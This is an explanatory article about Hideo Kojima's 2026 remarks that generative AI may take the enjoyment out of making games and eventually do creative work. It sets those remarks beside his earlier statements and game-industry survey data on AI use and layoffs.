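# Hideo Kojima's worry that AI will take a key role in creative work

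## What Kojima said, and where

Hideo Kojima is a Japanese video game director, born in Tokyo in 1963. He joined the publisher Konami in 1986 and a year later released *Metal Gear*, a game in which the player sneaks past guards instead of shooting them. The series it started made him famous. hube's *Hideo Kojima*, a magazine profile, presents him as the father of the stealth genre and the first gaming auteur, a director whose personal style is recognisable across his work. Kojima left Konami in 2015 and founded his own studio, Kojima Productions, on 16 December that year. In its first game, *Death Stranding* (2019), the player carries cargo on foot across a ruined America. A sequel followed in 2025.

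In the autumn of 2026, Kojima told a group of reporters that he welcomed the way artificial intelligence speeds up production, but that it could take away the enjoyment of making things. He added that AI might one day do the creative work too. He made these remarks in two answers during a long interview that was mostly about other topics. Games and technology sites repeated them in English, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, with changes in wording.

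### The interview of 30 October 2026

The occasion was the tenth anniversary of Kojima Productions, which the studio is marking with an exhibition at the Azabudai Hills Gallery in Tokyo from 31 October to 20 December 2026. The official page, *10th ANNIVERSARY EXHIBITION BEYOND THE STRAND* (2026), lists exhibits including a book report Kojima wrote in high school, footage of the earliest prototype of *Death Stranding* and early ideas for the sequel's ending. A 24-hour video link connects the gallery to the studio's office. *コジプロ10周年展覧会リポート* (2026), a report on the press preview by the Japanese games magazine Famitsu, describes an exhibition divided into "phases" that follow the studio's ten years.

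Kojima spoke to the press at that preview, on 30 October. His reasons for showing so much working material are relevant to what he said about AI. He wanted visitors to see what sort of people make games, and how. He said some of the drafts on the walls look rather clumsy, and he hoped young visitors would see them, think they might be able to do this too, and go into creative work. He told the reporters that playing games is fun, but making them is more fun.

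The first account of the session, *「作っている過程が本当のものづくり」* (もぐ水, 2026), appeared on the Japanese games site Game\*Spark on 1 November. The quotation from Kojima in its headline translates roughly as "the process of making is the real *monozukuri*". *Monozukuri* literally means "making things", but in Japanese it also suggests craft and care. On 4 November, *Hideo Kojima says AI lacks what makes the creative process fun* (Đorđe P, 2026) presented parts of the Game\*Spark interview in English on the games site Automaton. GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear creator Hideo Kojima says he'll be dead by then* followed on 5 November and relied on Automaton's translation.

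A separate report of the interview comes from China. DoNews' *小岛秀夫谈工作室十周年*, published on 10 November, is a question-and-answer transcript from its sister site A9VG, which interviewed Kojima at the exhibition together with the other media. It gives both his answers on AI at length, including a passage about the studio's own staff that is important to the argument. The account below presents his remarks in the same order as the transcript.

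Kojima said only "AI", but he described generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound, video or code after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. A person steers such a system with a prompt, an instruction usually given in words. An image generator, for example, turns a prompt into a picture. Kojima's argument also depends on distinguishing the process of making something, including all the trials and corrections along the way, from the product, the finished thing considered apart from how anyone made it.

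### The first answer: from tools to "executors"

Kojima was responding to a fairly technical question about the spread of AI through game graphics and motion capture (the recording of actors' movements for animation). He was asked whether he thought current technology was good enough for the stories he wanted to tell.

Kojima began by looking back forty years to when he entered the industry. Games were flat, characters couldn't speak, and the sound was electronic beeping. Games then went from sixteen colours to tens of thousands, and later to 3D, before developers began working with real actors and musicians. Storage and schedules still limited developers, but each year they could do things they couldn't do the year before. He described these changes without complaint, since in his view games have always depended on technology more than most entertainment does.

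Kojima then turned to AI, saying with a laugh that everyone presumably wanted to hear him on it. He described it as part of the same development as Photoshop and word processors, tools that made people's work more convenient and efficient. But as AI kept getting cleverer, he said, the tool turned into an "executor" (the word in DoNews' transcript), somebody who carries out the work.

Kojima explained the word using his own studio as an example. Some of his employees are responsible for the core ideas, while others make things to a creator's instructions, which he regards as a different kind of job. That second job can be called execution work. Idea work is deciding what to make and judging whether the result is right. Kojima said that once AI can take on the execution work, the people who used to do it will have to move to idea work, and he expected this to be a big change.

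Kojima said shorter schedules are a good thing, and he took the trend to be inevitable. His reservation was personal. He said the best part of drawing is the drawing itself, more than the moment when the picture is done, and the pleasure of making a clay pot is in shaping it by hand. Telling a computer what to make, asking for a change and getting a new version in an instant is fine and very efficient, he said, but a bit boring as "creation" in his sense of the word. He also mentioned model kits, jigsaw puzzles and Lego. The finished shape of a kit is the same whoever builds it, and the fun lies in putting it together.

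The kits are an odd example for a director known for his ideas. A person building a model kit decides almost nothing about the result, because the manufacturer has done all the idea work and printed the instructions. The builder only has to execute the plan, and Kojima presents that as the enjoyable part. Judging by his own examples, then, the pleasure he worries about comes largely from the kind of work that AI takes over first. Moving the staff to idea work may keep them employed, but it would not restore that pleasure.

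Kojima then said he was a little worried about what would become of the enjoyment of creating. He thought the next five to ten years should be all right, but that AI might eventually be able to do the creative work too if it kept developing without restraint. He said, laughing, that he would no longer be alive by then, so he wanted to pass the baton to younger people and let them decide what to do.

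### The second answer: creation and "goods"

A reporter then asked what the future would demand of human creators if AI is going to replace more and more work. Kojima answered that the way the work gets done will change more than the demands on creators. Until now, he said, he has come up with ideas and given instructions, and people working under him have carried them out. He said computers will carry them out from now on, and efficiency will go up.

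But real creation, Kojima said, is more than getting a thing made. The efficient way is enough for someone who only wants to produce "goods", while for a creator the interesting part is the middle of the process. He gave the example of composing, which means trying things over and over rather than requesting a certain kind of piece, waiting for it and approving it. In the English version quoted by GamesRadar+, he said this repeated trying "gets my adrenaline pumping". He did not want a future without it.

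The "someone" who delivers the finished piece in the composing example could be a human composer, and Kojima would still not count the exchange as creation. Earlier in the same session he said much the same about his work with musicians. He wants to make the music with them while he makes the game, and doesn't want to receive a finished song to use for promotion. His complaint, then, is about ordering a result and accepting it, whoever or whatever supplies it. That conflicts slightly with his description, a minute before, of how he has always run his studio.

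Kojima's most hopeful remark that day also came in the second answer. He said that making things has become simpler and much more efficient, and that people might build a good future with this, depending on how they use it. He closed by repeating that real creation is different from merely manufacturing goods.

### Two translations of one forecast

The English and Chinese versions derive separately from the same spoken Japanese, so where they agree, as they mostly do, the reader can be fairly confident of what Kojima said. The table compares Automaton's English, as GamesRadar+ and Đorđe P quote it, with a plain translation of the Chinese where the two differ.

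| Point | English version | Chinese version, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | AI "has made things even more efficient" | Efficiency will rise and schedules will shorten |
| Prompting for a picture | "not a form of creation I find particularly interesting" | A bit boring, as he understands creation |
| His concern | "I'm worried about where things are headed" | He is a little worried |
| The condition | "if AI remains unrestricted" | If AI goes on developing with no restraint |
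| What AI may do | Start "playing a key role even in the creative field" | Be fully able to do even creative work |
| His own absence | He "won't be around anymore" | He will no longer be in this world (laughs) |

Some of these differences are small, but the first affects what Kojima seems to be reporting. The English wording sounds as if AI had already shortened the studio's schedules, while the Chinese sounds like an expectation about the industry.

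The differences in the forecast matter more. "Unrestricted" makes an English reader think of laws that somebody ought to impose. The Chinese phrase describes how the technology grows, and a reader could take it as a point about regulation or just about speed. AI could be "playing a key role" while a human director stays in charge and relies heavily on it. "Fully able" is a stronger claim about ability, though it leaves open whether anyone would hand the work over.

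In the Chinese transcript, Kojima uses the same expression, *chuangyi gongzuo* (creative or idea work), for the work that AI might master and, a few sentences earlier, for the work that displaced staff must move into. His forecast can then be read as being about those staff, who may find, after moving from execution work to idea work, that AI can do that too. The English version loses this link because "the creative field" sounds like the arts in general.

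Neither version shows how strongly Kojima put it in Japanese, so "key role" and "fully" are weak evidence on their own. Both versions support the weaker claim that AI may later do the idea work too if a condition is met, but neither gives a date. Tagliaferri's Italian report of 5 November, *Per Hideo Kojima l’intelligenza artificiale è efficiente*, does not help decide between them because it matches the English nearly sentence for sentence.

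### What the headlines made of it

Most people who heard about the interview probably saw it as a headline, and the headlines differ more than the translations do. The Japanese headline quoted him on process. A day later, もぐ水 (2026) reused the interview for the trade site GameBusiness.jp in *コジマプロダクション設立10周年*, under a title about the anniversary and the studio's business plans, with creation in the age of AI as one item among several. The Chinese headline didn't mention AI.

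English-language coverage shifted the emphasis of Kojima's remarks. In Đorđe P's headline, Kojima says that AI lacks what makes the creative process fun. That is close to what he meant, but he was talking about prompting AI for a finished result, not about AI in general. GamesRadar+ led with his joke that he will "be dead by then" and his worry that AI will eventually play a key role in creative work. The story is more balanced than its headline, and mentions that he earlier called AI "more of a friend" that could handle tedious tasks.

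This distorts the joke most. In the room it was an aside with a laugh, and it led to a serious point, that younger people should choose what happens next. At the top of a news story it reads as gloomy. The joke is also a rough clue to when he expects trouble. Kojima is 63, so he would be 73 at the end of the ten years he considers safe. Since he jokes that he will be dead by the time the trouble comes, he probably doesn't expect it right after those ten years.

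Reports further from the source mostly dropped the caution in Kojima's remarks. TweakPC's *Hideo Kojima warnt vor KI und sieht Kreativität in Gefahr* (2026), a German report of 6 November, has him warning against AI and seeing creativity in danger. He had said he was worried about enjoyment, and creativity could flourish while fewer people enjoy the making, or the reverse. PlayGround.ru's Russian headline, *Хидэо Кодзима назвал разработку игр с использованием нейросетей унылой и неинтересной*, claims that he called game development with neural networks dull and uninteresting. He had used "boring", or a similar word, to describe ordering up a result from a computer, and had said that faster development was good.

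### The argument in five steps

Kojima's two answers contain a five-step argument, though he was speaking off the cuff and did not set out the steps in order. He was surer of some steps than of others. The first four can be true even if the fifth never happens.

1. **AI takes over execution work.** Kojima treated this as already beginning, with tools that have turned into executors, and as bound to continue.

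2. **The people who did that work must move to idea work.** The "must" is his. He did not say whether a studio needs that many people with ideas, or whether those who are good at execution would want the change.

3. **Instructing a machine replaces making.** Someone who used to draw the picture now prompts for it, looks at the result and asks for corrections.

4. **The enjoyment of making is lost.** This was his actual worry, and he expressed it mildly. It concerns the maker's experience only: the pictures could be excellent and the loss would be the same.

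5. **AI may later do the idea work too.** He put this beyond the next five to ten years and made it depend on AI developing without restraint. If it happened, it would also close the way out that the second step offers to displaced staff.

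## What he had said about AI before

Kojima was interested in AI well before image generators and chatbots reached the public. In 2018, Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, wrote to Elon Musk that Kojima had visited and talked about how important he considered future work in AI. Kotaku quoted that email in June 2026 and called Kojima's attitude to the technology "difficult to discern". His attitude is easier to understand when his statements are arranged by date and the work he would give to AI is distinguished from the work he would keep.

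### New York, June 2023

The documentary *Hideo Kojima: Connecting Worlds* premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on Saturday 17 June 2023, a date announced by Anime News Network and consistent with Axios' review, *Hideo Kojima documentary is a missed opportunity* (2023). Afterwards, Kojima took questions from the games presenter Geoff Keighley, including one about his plan to live forever by making an AI of himself. Sports Illustrated's *Hideo Kojima says he will one day become an AI* shows that he had talked about this before.

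Kojima answered through an interpreter that he didn't think AI would take over, and that "Humans should be above it." According to Eric Francisco's report for GamesRadar+, he said he would give an AI orders and "gut" it if it didn't listen. He then gave the example of a big-budget game that takes about 600 people four years to make. He said AI might cut that to 300 people and speed up the work, though the creator would still need time to give the orders. He called this an exciting future. The audience cheered the line about humans, but Francisco noticed a muted response to the staffing example.

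The transcript in Cinema Daily US's *Tribeca Festival : Hideo Kojima* has the creator "learn" what to do where Francisco has "order", and it has AI helping Kojima to "elevate war" where Francisco has "elevate more". "Elevate war" is surely a mishearing, so Francisco's version is probably the better one. Kojima doesn't mention in either version what would happen to the 300 people no longer needed. He raised that subject himself in November 2026, when he spoke of staff having to move to idea work.

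### Rehashes, rigs and a "friend"

In an interview with hube in the spring of 2025, Kojima gave a fuller reason for keeping people in charge. He said AI needs an enormous database and can only process, refine and organise what already exists. He called the result a "second brew", like tea made from used leaves. He said AI could produce formulaic blockbusters, sequels, remakes and imitations of dead artists, but not a work for which no reference data exists. He allowed that this might change in perhaps 50 years.

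He compared the situation to a racing game in which the player drives against a "ghost", a recording of an earlier run. In his view, people must keep doing things AI has no data on, but their lead is only temporary because AI will absorb the new data and follow. Kojima treated this as a challenge.

In August 2025 he appeared on a panel in Riyadh with his friend Nicolas Winding Refn, the Danish film director. He named AI as the third technical revolution in games, after 3D graphics and online play, according to GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima thinks video games are in the middle of a major shift*. He also described the best-documented use of AI in his own production. For *Death Stranding 2* the studio scanned actors and built a machine-learning "rig", the set of digital controls that moves a character's face and body. He wanted realism, with the scanned actors moving in an "analog" way, and the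 process did not save time. Notebookcheck's *Hideo Kojima says AI is “a friend,” not a threat to creativity* quotes him saying twice that it took a lot of time and rating the result as "okay".

In October 2025, Kojima told Rolling Stone Brasil at a games fair in Brazil that AI would make remakes and sequels in the future. He had released a sequel himself four months earlier and saw nothing wrong with sequels as business. But he called it dangerous for an industry to make only those, according to the translation in MP1st's *Hideo Kojima Thinks AI Will Eventually Create Remakes and Sequels* (2025).

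The "friend" remark comes from a short Instagram video that WIRED Japan posted after visiting his studio. Palumbo gives it in full in *Hideo Kojima Sees Creating Together with AI*. Kojima said that many people use AI to come up with ideas, but that he would lead the creative part himself and leave AI the "tedious tasks" to lower costs and save time. He pictured himself staying "one step ahead" in the future, much as in the racing game. He didn't say which tasks are tedious. Notebookcheck's examples of animation, motion capture and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters are its own.

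### December 2025: AI inside the game

In an interview CNN published in December 2025, quoted in Carcasole's *Hideo Kojima Speaks on GenAI*, Kojima said he was less interested in having AI create visuals than in using it in "the control systems". Each player moves and handles a controller differently, he said, and AI could compensate for those differences. It could also make enemies, which in most games behave little like real people, respond to a player's experience and habits. He said this would give the game more depth.

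This statement expresses interest and doesn't amount to a rule against AI-generated pictures. The software it concerns runs while somebody plays, so no artist has to lose work to it. As Carcasole points out, players have long been used to clever enemies, such as the creature that hunts them in *Alien: Isolation*.

Kojima did not assign any tasks to AI in WIRED's video, which TheTVDB's *Hideo Kojima Answers Hideo Kojima Questions* (2025) dates to 20 December. He was answering a question about whether he had predicted the present in *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001). Journalists often cite that game and *Metal Gear Solid 4* (2008) as early warnings about AI, because in both a hidden group of AIs controls much of the world. Kojima disagreed about *Metal Gear Solid 2*. In PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima says MGS2 was never about AI*, he says it is about digital society, in which nothing anyone writes ever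 fades and opinions collide directly. He describes the story as being about data "gaining a will of its own", a future he did not want but thinks is arriving. Many people would call that AI, but his own reading is a reason not to treat the games' plots as his position on generative AI.

Several other interviews that year dealt with people who use AI or consume what it makes. Automaton West's *Death Stranding 2 is Hideo Kojima’s way of telling us* reported his anxiety that the internet and AI would take over people's decisions, because "Humans need coincidence." He told the Washington Post that films, novels, music and games no longer seem special because people can passively enjoy an endless stream of them, and that AI will probably speed this up. GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima says AI could "play a role"* also quotes him as saying that this abundance has opened up worlds that many people in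 the twentieth century could not reach. In an interview with Nikkei Xtrend, summarised in Insider Gaming's *Hideo Kojima Compares AI to Smartphones, Says There’s No Going Back*, he saw no point in saying that people shouldn't use AI, but he thought it could spoil them and suggested having days without it.

### The AI-made film and "Art is life"

On 26 May 2026 Refn released a teaser for a six-minute film made with AI. It advertised a Prada event in New York, where he and Kojima were presenting their exhibition *Satellites II*. They appear as space travellers who crash-land on an alien planet and end up at the Chelsea Hotel, where the event took place. Their previous exhibition, in Tokyo, had also used AI in a small way. In 032c's *Are Video Games the New Movies?*, Refn describes cassettes that visitors could take home, with the pair's conversation translated into other languages by AI.

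Accounts of Kojima's part in the film differ. PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima finally gets to go to space* describes him as making it with Refn, while Creative Bloq credits the teaser to Refn's studio, byNWR. In a statement printed by Kotaku (2026), Refn says that the idea came from a feeling he shares with Kojima, of being split from one consciousness, that he created the film with Prada, and that it explores "new creative possibilities through AI technology". Kojima's likeness certainly appears in the film, presumably with his agreement, but there is no good evidence that he directed it or wrote any of the prompts. The film does show that he was willing to have his likeness used in AI-made pictures half a year after telling CNN that such pictures interested him less.

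TweakTown's *Hideo Kojima calls AI a 'janitor for creative chores'* reported that fans disliked it and that some found it at odds with the themes of *Metal Gear*. The following month the Washington Post profiled the exhibition and included new remarks from Kojima. "Art is life," he said. He thought AI might be able to create art in 50 or 100 years, but he didn't expect to live to see it and said, "I'm not interested in it." He said it was up to young people how the technology is used. The word "janitor" has since been repeatedly quoted as his, but in the passage that Kotaku reproduces, it appears in the newspaper's paraphrase of his view, which is that AI is most useful for cleaning up the routine parts of creative work, while people must remain present for the making of the art itself.

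### DLSS 5 and a change of lighting

His last statement before the exhibition was about DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling), software from the chip maker Nvidia that runs on the player's graphics card and alters a game after its makers have finished it. Earlier versions mainly used AI to sharpen a low-resolution picture or insert extra frames, so the player saw roughly what the developers had made, only crisper and smoother. DLSS 5 also reworks the light and surfaces in each picture to look more like a photograph while the game is running.

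Nvidia's first demonstration of DLSS 5, earlier in 2026, drew complaints that it changed how characters looked, most famously Grace Ashcroft, the heroine of *Resident Evil Requiem*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that he didn't love "AI slop" either and that DLSS 5 was something else. The technology reached players in September with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*, according to GamingBolt's *Metal Gear Creator Doesn’t Like AI Tech Like DLSS 5* (2026). The dispute also involved *Death Stranding 2*. GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima addresses AI after DLSS 5 hit Death Stranding 2* doesn't explain how, but reports that the episode left a bad taste in Kojima's mouth.

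In an episode of the Koji10 podcast that the games press reported on 5 October, Kojima said he had "mixed feelings" about AI. He said it is good at colouring old photographs and could easily restore old films, which people still do by hand, and he thought remakes might one day stop altogether. But he wouldn't want anyone to change his own work too much. "There was a reason I chose a particular lighting setup," he said, adding that it would be different if AI understood those intentions.

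Lighting is a good example because it guides where players look and what they fear, and can make the same face seem kind or tired, though it is easy to mistake for decoration. A program that brightens a dark corner for realism, without asking the director, may reveal something he wanted hidden. When asked about AI making changes of its own accord, Kojima said he wouldn't like that, then added that it might be different if he controlled the AI in his own work, though he wasn't sure.

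Even so, he expected the technology to become standard. "Maybe AI will eventually do all that automatically," he said, and "I don't much like the idea." GamingBolt takes "all that" to mean the work of production teams in general. In GamesRadar+'s account, the sentence follows a passage on remastering music and restoring films, so the claim is much narrower.

### From control to enjoyment

The table sets out how Kojima divided the work on the occasions when he did so.

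| Occasion | For AI | For people | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribeca, June 2023 | Faster production with fewer staff | Giving the orders | Humans should be above AI |
| hube, spring 2025 | Sequels, remakes, imitations | What nobody has yet imagined | AI only reworks existing material |
| WIRED Japan, October 2025 | Tedious tasks | Leading the creative part | Lower cost, less time |
| CNN, December 2025 | Adapting controls and enemies to the player | Visuals, by implication | Deeper play |
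| Washington Post, June 2026 | Creative chores | Art | "Art is life" |
| Koji10, October 2026 | Restoring old films and photographs | Choices such as lighting | AI doesn't understand his intentions |

The November remarks don't reverse any of this. Kojima still welcomed the efficiency he had wanted from his "friend". His forecast wasn't new either, since he had allowed for original work by AI in the spring of 2025. His points about not living to see it and leaving the matter to the young both date from June 2026. He did add a reason for caution, the maker's enjoyment, which appears nowhere in the table.

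Kojima had talked about enjoying his work before, but in relation to age and money. At Tribeca he said he was having fun and wanted to keep going as long as he lived, and in GamingBolt's *Metal Gear Creator Wants to Keep Working With His Own Hands “Forever”* (2025) he imagines getting rich from a bestseller and being bored. His complaint about audiences who take in films and games without effort is closest to the November worry, which was about makers in a similar position.

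The new reason matters because better AI wouldn't remove it. An AI that followed orders and understood why Kojima had put a lamp where he did could meet his earlier demand for control, as he more or less conceded on the podcast. But it wouldn't help somebody who enjoys placing the lamps, because the better it understood, the less they would have left to try out.

The two views also conflict somewhat. The AI "friend" was supposed to take the tedious tasks, but another person might well call shaping clay or assembling a kit tedious. Kojima may have had different tasks in mind, but he has never said which ones he considers tedious. He may also have been speaking from different roles. In 2025 he spoke as a director, who gives up little when AI takes over drawing that his staff did anyway, while in November he spoke, at least for a few sentences, as someone who does the drawing himself.

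His tone has also cooled, from an "exciting future" in 2023 to an idea he doesn't much like in October 2026. This is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks, because a cheerful festival audience prompted the earlier remark and the later one came after a dispute involving his own game.

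## Which studio work AI carries out, and what happens to the people who did it

In the first two steps of Kojima's argument, AI takes over execution work and the people who did it move to idea work. These steps hold only if a studio's work divides into those two kinds.

Some such division is hard to avoid with a large staff. According to a February 2026 paper for Japan's economy ministry by the Computer Entertainment Supplier's Association (CESA), the trade body of Japanese game companies, the largest console games have up to 300 people working on them at a time, take four years or more and cost at least 4 billion yen. No director could draw, model and animate a game of that size alone, so most of the staff make things that somebody else has asked for.

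### One character, from brief to movement

An invented example of those people's work is a character the player talks to for about two minutes, an old woman with a bad leg who runs a ferry.

A game character begins as a one-page brief, which a writer and a designer base on the story and the rules of the game. The brief describes who the character is, what the player needs from them and how close the camera will come. The director approves it. A language model can suggest names and histories or draft the whole page, and the writer then chooses what to keep and rewrites it.

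A concept artist receives the brief and returns sketches, usually starting with many small, rough outlines and ending with a sheet that shows the character from the front, side and back. The artist decides what to offer, and the art director chooses. Image generators are well established at this stage because a picture that only has to suggest something can be wrong in places. Automaton West's *Over 50% of Japanese game companies use AI in development* (2025) describes how Level-5, the maker of *Professor Layton*, used an image generator in 2023 to make reference images for its artists and parts of backgrounds. Capcom has experimented with Google's models to brainstorm and to prototype the objects that fill out a scene, such as television sets.

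A modeller then turns the sheet into a mesh, a surface built from small flat polygons. The sheet doesn't show how thick the coat is or what is under the collar, so the modeller decides. The modeller also places rings of polygons around the mouth and the joints, where the surface will bend. Some generative AI systems produce a mesh from a picture or a prompt. They work better for rigid objects, such as a television, than for a talking face, which has to bend. A modeller often has to rebuild a generated face before anyone can animate it.

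A texture artist wraps the grey mesh in images that give each part its colour, shine and fine bumps, deciding how old the coat looks and where salt has stained it. Generative AI can make cloth, rust or skin textures from a prompt and enlarge textures that are too coarse. Level-5 also used its image generator to enlarge images.

Next, a rigger puts a skeleton of joints inside the mesh and sets how strongly each joint pulls on each point of the surface. In the most common method, the software works out where each joint alone would move a point, then averages those positions using weights that add up to 1. A point on the elbow might have a weight of 0.5 for the upper arm and 0.5 for the forearm. When the arm bends sharply, the average lands inside the arm and the elbow looks pinched, so the rigger corrects it. Software can now use machine learning to place joints and estimate weights, but Kojima's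 studio saved no time when it used a machine-learning rig for *Death Stranding 2*.

Finally, an animator uses the rig to make her walk, turn and pull the rope, either by setting poses and adjusting the movement between them or by cleaning up a recording of an actor. This produces a library of movements. Generative AI can produce a movement from a prompt or from ordinary video. In 2025 Sega was using image, motion and code generation for internal testing, according to Automaton West.

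Kojima has described how much of a performance depends on instructions that aren't in the script and have to be given on the spot. In the transcript published by DoNews, he recalls that the pandemic kept him in Tokyo while his actors were in a Los Angeles studio. His team tried twice to connect the two places with dozens of phones, monitors and tablets, but he couldn't direct properly. He needed to stand in front of an actor and say where to start a movement and where to let the emotion out. He was finally able to direct this way through a life-size two-way video link, the same technology that now connects the Tokyo exhibition to his office.

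### The decisions nobody wrote down

The ferrywoman's brief gives her a bad leg without specifying which. The concept artist chooses the left because it looks better beside the ferry's rail. The texture artist then makes the right boot look more worn, since it carries the ferrywoman's weight. The animator tries a few turns and finds that the ferrywoman looks most convincing when she reaches for the rail first. The director likes this and asks the writer for a line about the accident, so the work of carrying out the brief has now changed it.

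If idea work means deciding what to make and judging whether the result is right, all these people were doing some of it. Their decisions were smaller than the director's, and somebody could overrule them, but they were of the same kind. Kojima's division describes quite well who has authority in a studio, but it describes people's daily work much less accurately.

Generative AI fills in whatever a prompt leaves open, such as which leg is lame when the prompt is "an old ferrywoman with a limp." It usually does so with something typical of the work it learned from. The picture may be as good as an artist's, and the director can still approve or reject it. Many of the decisions the AI takes over are also ones that few people would miss, such as a rigger's choice of weights for the back of a button.

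The studio does lose the reasons behind the design. The concept artist could tell the texture artist why the left leg was stiff, and they could work out the boots together. If a generator makes the picture, the texture artist has to guess, or the boots come out evenly worn. Somebody can catch this later, but only by looking for it. The studio may also lose the animator's discovery about the rail, which came from trying several turns and noticing what was wrong with them. That discovery is still possible if an animator reworks the AI's first version, but not if a director accepts that version as it is.

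Kojima's first step is therefore larger than he presented it, because a machine that takes over execution work also takes over many small pieces of idea work, years before he thinks it might do "creative work".

### How many developers use it

The Game Developers Conference, a yearly trade event in San Francisco, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January. Of those surveyed, 36% use generative AI in their jobs. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. It was 47% among senior managers and 29% among the staff below them.

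The Japanese figures are far higher. A preview of CESA's annual report, released in September 2026, found that 85.8% of 1,349 respondents, most of them commercial game developers, used generative AI at work (林, 2026, *ゲーム開発者の生成AI活用が8割超に CESAが初調査 「業務効率化」に最大の期待*). In July, the Japan Online Game Association (JOGA) had reported that every online game company it surveyed used it (Amber V, *Generative AI use among Japanese online game companies at 100%*). However, *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (Outlook Respawn, 2026) reported in March that one survey found use had dropped to 29%, from 36% in 2025.

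| Survey | Who answered | Use of generative AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESA, mid-2025 | 54 Japanese companies | 51% of companies | Automaton West |
| GDC, January 2026 | Over 2,300 professionals, 54% of them in the US | 36% of people | GDC |
| Developer survey, March 2026 | Game developers | 29% of people | Outlook Respawn |
| JOGA, July 2026 | Japanese online game companies | 100% of companies | Amber V |
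| CESA, September 2026 | 1,349 people, mainly developers | 85.8% of people, 63.0% daily | 林 |

*Over 85% of Japanese game developers use generative AI in game development* (Zotomayor, 2026) describes a spike from 51% to 85.8% in a year, but the 51% is a share of companies and the 85.8% is a share of individuals. Use in Japan has probably grown, but the size of the increase can't be determined from these two figures. JOGA's 100% also doesn't measure how many people in each company use the tools. GDC's figure is 52% rather than 36% when the question is about whole companies or departments.

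Even so, the gap between countries looks real. Only about 1% of GDC's respondents live in Japan, and differences in wording are unlikely to explain the gap between GDC's 36% and the other survey's 85.8%. Most of Kojima's peers in Japan have already adopted the technology he is worried about.

In GDC's mostly Western sample, the share who think generative AI is bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, while only 7% now think it is good. GDC changed its survey this year and warns against exact comparisons, but the changes alone are unlikely to explain a rise of that size. Visual and technical artists were the most negative, at 64%, followed by designers and writers at 63%. Executives were more favourable than most, but only 19% of them saw a positive effect. Some people use AI despite objecting to it. One senior artist in Ukraine called AI theft and expected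 to get fired for not using it.

### Ideas first, finished art last

Kojima expects AI to carry out people's ideas now and perhaps to come up with ideas later. Developers seem to use it in almost the opposite way. Among the people in GDC's survey who use generative AI, 81% use it for research or brainstorming, 47% for daily tasks such as writing emails, 47% for help with code, and 35% for prototypes. Only 19% use it to generate assets (the pictures, models and sounds that make up a game), and 5% use it for features that players encounter directly.

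Those percentages cover only respondents who use AI. Among all respondents, about 29% use it for research or brainstorming, 7% for assets and 2% for features that players encounter.

Brainstorming can mean many things, and this survey combines it with research in one answer. A designer who chooses one of twenty ferry names suggested by AI is still doing the idea work. But AI already has a place in that work, and some companies want it to have a larger one. Of the 48 CESA member companies that answered a separate questionnaire, 22 hoped generative AI would help create new ideas and forms of expression, as 林 reports. More of them, 38, hoped for efficiency. Nature Asia describes a 2025 *Nature* paper by Microsoft researchers whose AI model generates playable-looking 3D scenes that follow a particular game's rules, so that designers can try out gameplay ideas.

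In Japan, by contrast, companies in CESA's 2025 survey said their most common use of AI was making visual assets such as characters, followed by writing stories and other text, and then programming. CESA's 2026 preview doesn't rank the uses, so it isn't clear whether that order still holds.

A generated asset may also never reach a player. Studios have always used placeholders, rough pictures or models that stand in until somebody makes the final ones, and generative AI can produce them quickly. An audio director in New York told GDC that nothing their studio makes with generative AI reaches players. A solo developer in Washington state uses AI to stay competitive but refuses to put its output into a game. *ゲーム開発者、生成AIの業務活用は「8割超」との調査結果をCESAが公表* (久田, 2026) reports similar habits at Japanese companies, where the most common safeguard is for a person to check and correct the output, and many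 companies restrict the tools or avoid using the output unchanged.

But a placeholder can influence the final art. If the team looks at a generated picture of a ferrywoman for six months, the artist who draws the final version may find that everyone already expects the same coat and face. Part of the idea would then come from the placeholder, even though the artist made the final picture.

Some AI-made material does reach the public, especially in advertising. A fifth of the AI users in GDC's survey use it for marketing or promotional content. According to a headline that accompanies Zotomayor's article, Level-5 has apologised for "careless use of AI" in some of its videos but blamed human error for other oddities that viewers had noticed. Outsiders can't easily tell how much more AI-made material there is. Amber V mentions a survey of people in creative jobs at Japanese companies in which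 59% of the companies used AI, and 71.4% of those did not actively disclose it.

AI has taken over parts of many execution jobs, mostly early in the process and in work that players don't see. These surveys show little sign that it has taken over whole jobs, from the brief to the finished character.

### Who has lost work

The games industry has still been cutting jobs at a high rate. In GDC's survey, 17% of respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous 12 months, and another 11% in the year before that. Among respondents in the United States, a third had lost a job over the two years.

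Employers seldom gave AI as a reason for layoffs. GDC asked people affected by layoffs for up to three reasons their employer had given, and 6% mentioned automation or AI, compared with 43% for restructuring, 38% each for budget cuts and market conditions, and 32% for cancelled projects. When GDC asked respondents for their own explanations, they also blamed mismanagement and greed, unrealistic expectations, tariffs and the adoption of AI tools.

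The 6% could be too low. Employers may not want to admit that software replaced people. AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the work, if investors move their money from games to AI companies, as one programmer in India described. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most of these layoffs would still have other causes.

The layoff figures for different professions fit poorly with Kojima's second step. Game designers, a group that includes writers, had the highest layoff rate in the past year, at 20%, while business staff had the lowest, at 8%. Of the groups surveyed, designers have the clearest claim to be the people with ideas. A modeller who retrained as a designer because AI does the modelling would be moving into the profession with the highest recent layoff rate.

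In the GDC survey, 48% of respondents who had been laid off had not yet found a new job. Among those laid off one to two years earlier, 36% still hadn't found one. GDC didn't ask what kind of work the others had found, so the survey can't show whether anyone had moved from execution work to idea work.

Illustrators outside games have reported a more direct effect. The Society of Authors, a British union that also represents illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the illustrators who answered, 26% said they had already lost work because of generative AI. Members with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and image generators have improved much since. An illustrator who sells single finished pictures is more exposed than a game artist, whose picture still has to be made into an animated model.

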